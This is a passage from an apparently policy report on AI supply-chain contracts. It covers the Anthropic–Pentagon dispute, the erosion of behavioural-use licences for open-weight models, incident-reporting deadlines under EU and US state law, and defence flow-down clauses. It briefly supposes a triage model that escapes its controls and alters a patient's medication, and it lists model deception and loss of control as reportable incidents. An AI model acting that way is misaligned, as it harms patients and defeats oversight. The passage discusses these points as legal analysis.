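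The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The second designation stands until the court acts.

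### What Anthropic could not see

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over two sentences in a contract that Anthropic had no means of enforcing. Judge Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude. Software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Claude has reportedly run inside Maven, a military AI system made by Palantir. If a strike planned with Maven killed civilians, Anthropic could not find out for itself whether Claude had played any part, because it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts.

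The prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare might not help either, because the strike might not count as autonomous if a human had made the final decision, even if Claude had helped to choose the target. When a customer stays within a limit on use, that limit gives the developer no right to learn what happened, so the developer needs a separate right to information after serious harm.

Asking without such a right can be risky. Michael distrusted Anthropic partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, but Michael still cited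 the question as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software.

A contract could prevent this misunderstanding by naming who may ask about an incident and stating that a question does not suspend service. If the details are secret, a reviewer with security clearance could examine them and tell the developer only whether the model contributed to the harm. Palantir would need a matching term in its own contract with the Pentagon, or it might have no right to answer.

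### Where the bargaining power came from

GSA could write the first draft, but it needed suppliers to accept the result. Companies warned that they might sell to agencies through contracts outside GSA if the terms were too burdensome. They could also press for changes by commenting on one public text instead of through many separate negotiations. They won narrower flow-downs and a cap on liability, although GSA kept its precedence rule and strengthened its right to suspend a model.

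Anthropic negotiated alone with a customer that had alternatives. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two prohibitions, Anthropic would have been harder to replace. But competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to refuse a customer, and the Pentagon might be able to designate them all under the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

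The Pentagon could also threaten Anthropic with far more than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Their main agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, because contractors and other customers would leave too. A private hospital that disliked a developer's terms could only buy another product. Lin treated the measures as an exercise of sovereign power, beyond what a customer can do under a contract.

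Courts may be slow to limit that power during a war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

Anthropic has more leverage elsewhere in the government. On 27 October, a month after the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude, with no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the company's relationship with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. The discount shows that civilian agencies still want the product, but not that they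 would accept usage limits they disliked.

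## Passing restrictions on through open-weight licences

A developer that sells access to a model can suspend customers who break its rules. It cannot do this once it publishes an open-weight model, because people can download and run the model anonymously. Some developers therefore use a *behavioural-use licence*, which forbids certain uses and requires copies and derivatives to carry the same restrictions. In public collections of models and software, licence labels rarely still show these restrictions by the time a model reaches an application, and US courts may not enforce them.

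### How the licences work

Suppose a developer publishes a language model under a licence that forbids medical use without human review. A programmer retrains the model on medical notes and uploads the result to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The maker of the triage tool downloads this version, builds it into the tool and sells the tool to the hospital. The developer has never dealt with the programmer, the tool's maker or the hospital.

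Three features of an open-weight licence should carry its use restrictions to everyone who receives the model. The licence permits copying only on certain conditions. It lists forbidden uses, either in its own text or in a policy that it incorporates. It also requires anyone who passes on the model, or a version derived from it, to attach the same terms, much like a flow-down clause but for recipients the licensor may not know.

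The licence conditions are enforceable through copyright, which forbids copying a protected work without permission. A user who breaks them loses that permission, and further copying becomes infringement. Copyright binds everyone, so the developer could sue the integrator even without a contract between them. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

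Anyone who uses an earlier version of Google's Gemma models accepts the *Gemma Terms of Use*, wherever they got the model. Anyone who distributes it must make the use restrictions "an enforceable provision" of any agreement that governs its use, tell recipients about them and supply a copy of the terms. Offering the model's functions over the internet counts as distribution, so the maker of the triage tool would have to put the restrictions into its contract with the hospital. Gemma's derivatives include retrained versions and new models that learn to imitate Gemma from its answers. If someone breaks the terms, Google may end their licence, and they must then delete every copy.

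Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, let the developer choose many of the restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that generates such a licence from ten mandatory clauses and up to 15 optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. The clauses they chose least often were those about activities that risk death or bodily harm, perhaps because few people expect a text model to cause either. A medical model released under one of these licences might therefore have no restriction that clearly applies to triage.

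Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* incorporates an acceptable-use policy through the same clause Meta used for Llama 3.2. The licence also has extra commercial terms for companies with very large numbers of users. A hospital that receives Llama inside a finished product is exempt from the commercial terms, but that exemption does not cover the acceptable-use policy.

Apache 2.0 and MIT are *permissive* licences, which allow any use and mainly require people to keep certain notices.

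| Licence | Limits on use | What a distributor must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL | Clauses the developer selects, on top of a standard set | Usually the original terms, even if the new product has its own licence |
| Llama 4 | Meta's acceptable-use policy and applicable law | A notice that names the Llama licence |
| Gemma, before version 4 | Google's prohibited-use policy and applicable law | The restrictions as an enforceable term, notice of them and a copy of the agreement |
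| Apache 2.0 or MIT | None | The licence text, with copyright and attribution notices |

### The move to permissive licences

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the new licence as clearer because developers can build on the model without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already made a similar change, according to McDuff and colleagues, restricting the use of its V3 model but releasing the later R1 under the MIT licence. The image generator Stable Diffusion moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back again.

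A switch like Google's leaves older models under their old terms. By the time Gemma 4 appeared, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, so integrators will continue to encounter both licences. If the maker of the triage tool replaced an earlier Gemma model with Gemma 4, the licence would no longer require it to pass Google's restrictions on to the hospital. A contract that only told the hospital to follow "the model developer's use policy" might then require nothing. The integrator should write the rule on nurse confirmation into the contract itself.

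Permissive licences are now the most common kind. McDuff and colleagues found that, of almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face in 2025, 61.5% had open-source licences and 12.1% had behavioural-use licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Permissive licences applied to 61.4% of them and acceptable-use policies to 21.2%, while most of the rest stated no licence. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but restrictions seem more common among popular models than among models in general.

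Some developers combine a permissive licence with a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500, mostly use Apache 2.0. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy, but neither the licences nor the *model cards* (the documents that describe each model) mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy has little legal effect, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists every condition for passing the model on. A hospital that reads only the licence would reasonably conclude that it may use the model for triage however it likes.

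European law may encourage permissive licensing. The EU AI Act generally exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from having to supply documentation to companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that adds use restrictions may lose this exemption. An integrator that chooses a permissively licensed model could therefore face fewer restrictions but also receive less information about the model.

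### How often use restrictions survive

The earlier calculation for a chain of agreements assumed that each contract had a 70% or 90% chance of containing a term. The measured rates for open models are much lower, at least on paper. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence data on 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into about 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They searched for code that named one of 9,112 models, checked that the program loaded it, and compared the model's licence with the project's.

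In 128,568 (35.5%) of 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application replaced the model's licence with one that conflicted with it. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, often with use restrictions, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application with a licence of the same type. The figure for copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay open on the same terms, was 25.3%. Programmers have used copyleft for decades, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

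The 35.5% figure depends on how one defines a conflict. A European Commission compatibility table designed for conventional software flagged only 3.2% of the same links because it does not account for AI-specific terms. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict when an application drops terms that the model's licence says must accompany the model. But many of the projects probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. An MIT licence on that code does not relicense the model, and whoever runs the program still gets the model from a page that shows the original terms. The figure therefore measures how often applications omit a model's restrictions, which is not always a breach, and does not measure how often people misuse the model.

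Restrictions seem to last longer when developers retrain one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 steps from a parent model to a retrained version. Most of these changes followed a consistent order, with Gemma and Llama licences near the start and several permissive or copyleft licences near the end. The Gemma licence changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains its restrictions.

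The licence stayed the same in the other 85% of steps, but many of those licences were permissive and had no restrictions to lose, so the overall rate doesn't measure how often restrictions are kept after retraining. Laufer and colleagues also found that a retrained model's card was about half as long as its parent's. In the triage example, the programmer who retrained the model might keep the right licence label but delete the paragraph warning that the model handles children's symptoms badly.

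### Lost notices under permissive licences

In a later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 routes from a training dataset through a model to an application to check whether people keep the notices that the MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause licences require. Keeping these notices is a much easier duty than passing on use restrictions. The three licences don't restrict use, so the results measure attribution and not safety limits.

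Many notices were missing at the source. Only 3.2% of the permissively labelled models included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample had both documents.

The audit then followed the few datasets and models that had complete documents. The dataset's copyright notice appeared in 16 of 58 linked models (27.59%), and the model's notice appeared in 121 of 2,104 linked applications (5.75%). The test looked for the exact wording, so an application that credited a model in different words would have failed.

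The two rates can't be multiplied to estimate the share of notices kept along the whole route, which would come out under 2%, because the 58 links start from well-documented datasets and the 2,104 start from well-documented models, and these are mostly different chains. Jewitt and colleagues found 27 applications that depended on both a well-documented dataset and a well-documented model, and 12 of them (44%) kept both notices. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that careful companies tend to appear in the same chains.

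The audit is still discouraging for safety terms. Copying a notice takes almost no effort and does not limit what a company can sell. If most applications omit even the notice, a developer has little reason to expect the companies that make them to pass on a ban that could drive away customers.

### Whether a court would enforce the restrictions

Even a restriction that stays attached to the model may have no legal force. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably does not protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but training sets the weights automatically. Copyright also excludes purely functional methods, which weights resemble. Compiled software is also a string of numbers, and copyright does protect it, but Henderson and Lemley argue that it differs because a compiler translates code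 that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights.

If they are right, the conditional grant fails, because the developer is giving permission for something that needed none. The developer would have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. If the programmer who retrained the triage model uploaded it under an MIT licence, the programmer would have broken the original terms, but the integrator would have seen only the MIT licence. Google's terms treat use as acceptance, but Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that the user had no notice of.

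A contract claim can also fail because of *pre-emption*, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims. The rule can apply even when copyright does not protect the material. Courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that an ordinary two-party contract is not pre-empted. Another court ruled in 2022 that the lyrics site Genius could not use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius did not own.

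Safety restrictions are more likely to survive pre-emption than bans on building a competing model. Henderson and Lemley note that a ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code protects privacy or public safety rather than control over copying. They think such terms should survive unless the terms disguise a commercial restriction. On that reasoning, a rule requiring human review of triage decisions would be among the easier terms to defend, but only against someone who had agreed to it.

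Chae and colleagues accept the doubts about copyright but would rewrite the licences instead of abandoning them. Their revised version of Apache 2.0 covers legal rights besides copyright and includes the acceptable-use policy as an exhibit. This would make it easier to prove what a direct recipient accepted, but it could not create a property right in the weights or bind an integrator that saw a different licence.

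Other legal systems may be more favourable to developers. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for breach of a copyleft software licence. But that case concerned code written by people, so it does not settle how a French court would treat model weights.

As of 2025, according to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its AI use terms. Developers had only suspended accounts, which does not affect a downloaded model. Henderson and Lemley suggest that one reason for the reluctance is that many developers trained their models on text from websites whose terms may forbid it. They would therefore make unsympathetic plaintiffs, and a defeat could weaken such terms for everyone. The copyright question still had no settled precedent in 2026, according to Chae and colleagues.

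Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly than let companies do so through licences, which can also discourage research and competition. A public authority can act against a user who never accepted a licence. In *People v. Sol Ecom* (2024), for example, the complaint sought civil penalties under California business law and described how people had modified open models to make intimate images without consent.

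### Labels, platform checks and tracking tools

Better labels would help people who want to comply. McDuff and colleagues' website gives each licence a unique identifier and records its template version, so that software can look up the exact restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues' prototype, LicenseRec, compares the licences of all a product's components and suggests a compatible one. It found a valid alternative for 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications. Choosing that alternative corrects the label, but the integrator still has to build the confirmation button.

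Chae and colleagues also suggest that platforms automatically copy information about a model's origins to every retrained version, with a digital signature to show that nobody has altered the model card. At present, that information is often missing. Only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face are listed with the model they came from, and 7.1% with their training data.

Platforms are in the best position to check whether licence restrictions are passed on, because most people obtain open models through them. Hugging Face could refuse an upload that names a Gemma model as its parent but claims an MIT licence. Most applications on GitHub had complete licence documents but few models on Hugging Face did, which suggests that platform design matters. GitHub users customarily put a licence file at the top of each project, while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label on the model's page. However,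 the difference could also arise because the two sites attract different users and hold different kinds of work.

A platform can also require people to accept the terms before downloading a model, which gives the developer a contract with each of them and evidence that they saw the restrictions. It can remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Both steps lose their effect once somebody posts a copy elsewhere. A strict check on declared parent models could backfire by encouraging uploaders to leave the parent's name out.

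Tracking tools might find some of those copies. McDuff and colleagues point to *fingerprints*, hidden patterns that identify a model, and *watermarks*, hidden patterns in its output. Either could help a developer show that the triage tool contains its model, but not how the hospital uses the tool. McDuff and colleagues expect that developers will also need complaints from the public. Smaller developers may lack the staff to investigate them.

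Remote controls cannot replace licence restrictions. Google reserves the right in its older terms to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how the company could do so for a copy running offline on a hospital's own server. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Henderson and Lemley say no current method reliably stops someone with the weights from undoing that training.

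It is also unclear how much any of these measures would reduce harm. Chae and colleagues leave that question to future research and suggest comparing misuse rates between well-documented and poorly documented models.

### What a multilateral framework could do

A multilateral framework cannot bind anonymous downloaders, who have not joined it and would gain little by joining. It also cannot recall a model already on thousands of computers.

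A multilateral framework could bind the platforms that most model downloads pass through. They could promise to require a complete licence file, compare each upload with the model it is declared to be based on, and act on a warning from any member. If one platform removed a dangerous model, the others could look for the same file, since identical copies are easy to recognise, though retrained copies are harder to match. Wrongly accused uploaders would need a way to appeal, because a shared blocklist could spread one platform's mistake to all the others.

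Integrators could promise the other members to keep certain safeguards regardless of the model's label. The maker of the triage tool would then have to require nurse confirmation under the framework, even if it had received the model under an MIT licence. A permissive licence does not stop a company from accepting extra duties in a separate agreement, and the promise would not depend on copyright in the weights.

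Such an agreement may also be safer from pre-emption. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge rejected the social media company X's attempt to use its terms of service against a firm that collected public posts. The judge objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users and distinguished them from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A framework that companies negotiate and sign looks more like such a contract, though no court has to follow that ruling.

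Companies that stay outside the framework would still escape these duties. A hospital could buy only from members, which would give integrators a commercial reason to join. That would not deter a person who downloads a model to commit fraud, so the most useful promises against deliberate misuse cover what developers do before release. Developers in the framework could agree to test whether someone can cheaply retrain a model for dangerous purposes, and to withhold the weights if so.

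## Reporting incidents back up and across the chain

Incident reports have to go from the hospital to the developer, the opposite direction to usage restrictions, because the hospital sees the harm but often only the developer can correct the model. Other hospitals also need a warning, even if they have no link to the first one, because a model that underrates chest pain in older women may do so in every triage tool built on it. A developer can write a restriction years before anyone breaks it, whereas a report starts when a busy nurse notices something wrong, and each day of delay exposes more patients.

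### Four legal deadlines

The EU and three US states set deadlines for reports to public authorities. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. In the triage example, the provider is the integrator. Since the July 2026 amendment, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises report to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

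The state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The reporting duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts the same day.

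| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
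| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | The state's emergency agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

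When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, and that New York's legislators rejected their governor's proposal to adopt the same rule. In New York, a well-founded suspicion is enough, so a developer's 72 hours there could run out before its 15 days in California begin.

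The state laws would probably not cover the chest-pain fault. They apply to "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of model weights that leads to injury, a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, caused only by help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or escape from human control. Even if wrong rankings killed 60 patients, the developer might not have to report it, because wrong rankings are not one of these causes.

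Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to inform the system's provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident. If the underlying model is a general-purpose one that poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the model's developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But the developer can report only the incidents it knows about, and whether the provider must tell it about them depends on their contract.

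### Nine days or three

Suppose each contract in the triage chain allows 72 hours from awareness to pass on a report, and each company uses all of it. The hospital tells the integrator on day 3, the integrator tells the host on day 6, and the host tells the developer on day 9, all without breaking a contract. If the four companies used a shared channel with the same limit, the developer would hear on day 3.

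A warning takes longer still to reach other hospitals. Suppose another hospital uses a rival tool built on the same model. If the warning passes from the developer through a host and another integrator under the same limits, it reaches that hospital on day 18. On a shared channel, it could arrive on day 3. If 50 such hospitals each misrank one patient a week, they would make about 129 errors before the warning arrived through the chain, compared with about 21 through the channel.

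A chain could match the channel's first result by allowing 24 hours per contract, but only if every company reported promptly. Measuring the deadline from when anyone in the chain first learns of the incident also helps, because the time then does not restart at each step.

During the nine days, the developer's reporting period under the state laws has not started, because it depends on what the developer knows. These laws could cover, for example, an incident in which a later version of the triage tool can act in the hospital's software, and the model escapes its controls, changes a patient's medication and injures the patient.

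| Event | Chain of agreements | Shared channel |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns of the incident | Day 9 | Day 3 |
| Its deadline in New York and Illinois | Day 12 | Day 6 |
| Its deadline in California | Day 24 | Day 18 |

The developer could meet every deadline in either column, so it has little reason under these laws to demand faster reports from its customers. It may lose this advantage if its own monitoring reveals the incident earlier. If its contract appoints the host to receive reports on its behalf, a regulator could also argue that the developer knew as soon as the host did.

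The European deadline is harder for the integrator to meet. If the 15 days start when the hospital learns of the incident, they begin before the integrator has heard anything. The integrator's question about the cause reaches the developer on day 9, and even an immediate answer could take six days to return through the host, arriving on day 15. After a death, the limit is ten days, so the answer would be five days late. The integrator may file an incomplete report first, but without knowing what went wrong.

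The words "where applicable" leave some doubt about when a deployer's awareness counts. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in 2025, it said it was preparing guidance on serious-incident reports. Either way, the law requires the hospital to inform the integrator immediately, even if a contract gives it 72 hours.

### Who has to help find the cause

After the first report, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must cooperate with the authorities during this work, but Schnurr finds that the article places no equivalent duty on the other companies in the chain. They must help only as far as Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements with suppliers, requires. On Schnurr's reading, this excludes a developer whose model the integrator bought through a host, even though the developer is most likely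 to know why the model underrates chest pain.

Schnurr suggests that industry build a common database or hub for AI incidents, as aviation and cybersecurity have done. Companies could use it to share reports along the chain and with others at the same level. The hub would need standard forms and safeguards for trade secrets, security and competition law. It could include incidents outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, where Schnurr also expects serious problems. An industry-run hub would probably be voluntary, so a company could read other companies' reports without filing any itself.

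### How little companies report in public

Public records suggest that few companies volunteer information about AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies must use these filings to tell investors about risks that matter financially.

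The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types. It also identified up to three roles in each incident: the deployer, the provider and the *upstream provider*, which supplied the part at fault. In the triage example, these would be the hospital, the integrator and the developer. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels closely matched a human coder's.

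For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. In 950 of these (half), no company involved disclosed the incident's type of risk before or after. In 845 they disclosed it both times, and in 99 only afterwards. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to information the public relies on. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves (1.7%).

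Providers had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed the system. The main results exclude upstream providers, but including them added only 53 incidents and left the share with no disclosure at about half. The number may be small because upstream components rarely cause harm, or because news reports rarely name the model inside a product.

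The study measures what companies tell investors, so it cannot show how often a hospital reports an incident to its supplier. Private reports could be much more common. The filings also don't cover companies that were not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The public databases are too slow to give early warning. The database's date for an incident fell a median of 117 days after the harm began, in the cases where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates. The databases also depend heavily on journalists, who are more likely to notice a chatbot that threatens a student than a triage tool that often rates urgency one level too low.

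Developers have a faster channel among themselves. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. This could help if the same technique defeats the safeguards of several models. But a hospital cannot use the agreement to report an incident, and an ordinary medical error does not fit easily into any of the three categories.

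MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a broader scheme that has accepted AI incident reports from companies and shared anonymised data with contributors since 2024. The scheme focuses on security, so it would work better as a model for the hub than as a substitute for it.

Some faults also affect several developers at once. One incident in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues concerns speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In tests published in 2020, all five made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, with average error rates of 35% and 19%. A report to only one developer would not have helped customers of the other four.

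### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no routine system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over handling the reports. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots, unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty, even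 if the FAA learns of the violation in another way.

An AI hub could copy the neutral recipient and the anonymous alerts. The protection from penalties is harder to copy because a nurse or an integrator has no licence from the developer's regulator to protect, but they can still face penalties under their contracts. If the hospital reports that nurses have been confirming urgency levels without reading the case, it admits to breaking the usage policy, and the developer may suspend the tool. The clause allowing suspension therefore discourages the hospital from reporting.

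The contract can deal with this by waiving the developer's right to terminate or claim damages for a first, unintentional breach that the hospital reports promptly. The developer could still pause the tool while patients were in danger.

Voluntary reports, including those in aviation, show how things go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. A rise in reports may only mean that more hospitals have started to use the system.

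### Drafting the duty

The contract should set a lower threshold for reporting than the law does, because a hospital is badly placed to judge whether an event meets a legal definition. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which AI led to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. The triage contract should cover both, since a wrong ranking is evidence of the same fault whether or not a nurse corrects it in time. But if the hospital had to report every correction immediately, the developer would soon stop reading the reports. The hospital could instead report injuries and repeated errors within 24 hours and send the rest in a monthly list.

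The contract also needs to define "awareness". Three nurses on different shifts may each see one wrong ranking without anyone noticing a pattern. If the reporting clock started only when the hospital's lawyers heard about the problem, weeks could pass first. The contract could instead start the clock when any nurse tells the shift supervisor about a wrong ranking, and require someone to review all corrections each week.

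For the minimum content, the state laws offer a starting point. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template. Their reporting systems have to record the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An engineer needs more than this:

- the versions of the model and the tool, with their settings
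- what the system did and what it should have done
- how often the fault has occurred
- which part seems to be responsible, if anyone knows
- what the hospital has done to protect patients in the meantime

Patients' notes are confidential, so the hospital or integrator could invent a note that produces the same error. The first report should go out even if some fields are empty. The state laws likewise let developers amend their reports later.

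A shared channel may receive several reports of one event. Allmendinger and colleagues followed a useful rule when they combined databases. They kept records separate if they were unsure whether the records described the same event, because a duplicate does less damage than a merger that erases an incident.

Getting access to logs is often the hardest part of an investigation. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. Schnurr notes that a provider that uses a model over the internet typically cannot see the logs on the model's side, and may have only partial access to a cloud service's logs. If a host deletes its logs after 30 days and a report takes nine days to arrive, the host has three weeks left to save the evidence. The contract should therefore require each company to preserve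 the relevant logs as soon as it receives a report, and state who may read them.

The confidentiality clause has to allow warnings. A standard promise to keep all information about the model secret could stop the hospital from telling another hospital about the fault. The contract should let each company share reports with authorities and, after removing the names of patients and the reporting hospital, with other users of the model. The companies can withhold details that would help an attacker until the developer has fixed the weakness.

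The state laws' whistleblower rules mainly cover a developer's own employees who work on critical safety risks, so they protect few of the people who are likely to notice a problem. In Illinois, a large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. The Act gives a nurse neither protection. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the three states, but the authorities are only required to review developers' reports. The triage contract should forbid retaliation against staff who report in good faith, and should bar the integrator from raising prices or ending service because the hospital filed a report.

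Finally, the developer needs a duty to warn its other customers, which the state laws do not impose. Authorities may pass reports to other parts of government, and each state will publish an anonymised annual summary, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries will come too late for a hospital already using the faulty model. New York's new office can add requirements for information after an incident and for "sharing plans and protocols", which might eventually close the gap.

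Schnurr recommends that suppliers share news of incidents in other systems that use the same component, and of any updates or recalls. A developer may hesitate because a warning can reduce its sales. A fixed threshold removes some of its discretion. For instance, the developer might have to warn every customer within 24 hours of reproducing the fault or receiving matching reports from two hospitals. The warning should suggest a temporary measure, such as having a nurse rank all patients with chest pain without the tool.

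### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Suppliers may worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. A useful report can describe the symptom, the version and the temporary remedy without including the model's weights or training data. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and their annual summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

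The fear of lawsuits has a stronger basis. The New York and Illinois laws do not let private parties sue over violations, and New York's preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as the governor's attempt to soften the threat of liability. But injured patients can still sue under other laws, and an exemption from public-records requests does not necessarily stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy of a report.

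Companies that stay silent about incidents also face legal risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite companies that settled SEC charges after telling investors that a risk was hypothetical when it had already materialised. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million over a data breach, and Facebook paid $100 million over the misuse of user data. These cases concern large listed companies and their investors, so they do not prove that a small integrator would save money by reporting.

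A report creates evidence that the developer knew about the fault, which makes later inaction harder to defend. The parties can make unfair inferences less likely by limiting the first report to what people observed and leaving the cause to the investigation. They can also agree that a report is not an admission of fault, but that clause would bind only the companies that signed it, so the patient's lawyer could still use the report in court.

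## What chains of agreements achieved in defence, data protection and cars

AI supply chains are too new to show how often companies keep safety promises that reach them through several contracts. Companies in three older fields have passed duties along this way for years. US defence contractors do it to protect military information, companies in Europe do it to protect personal data, and carmakers do it to divide safety work with their parts suppliers. Each level of suppliers is a *tier*. A first-tier supplier has a contract with the buyer, and a second-tier supplier has one with the first-tier supplier.

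### A defence clause that copies itself

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which hold sensitive but unclassified information. Clause 252.204-7012 of the DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, requires them to protect it. The January 2023 text, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), requires contractors to follow a standard called NIST SP 800-171, whose 110 requirements include *multi-factor authentication*, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password.

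A contractor must include the clause in every subcontract that involves the protected information, "without alteration, except to identify the parties". The clause itself contains this instruction, so each subcontractor must do the same for the next tier. No company in the chain may replace a precise duty with a vague one, as the integrator did with the nurse's review in the triage example. As in GSA's AI clause, the duty depends on who receives the data, so it usually doesn't apply to a subcontractor that never receives protected information.

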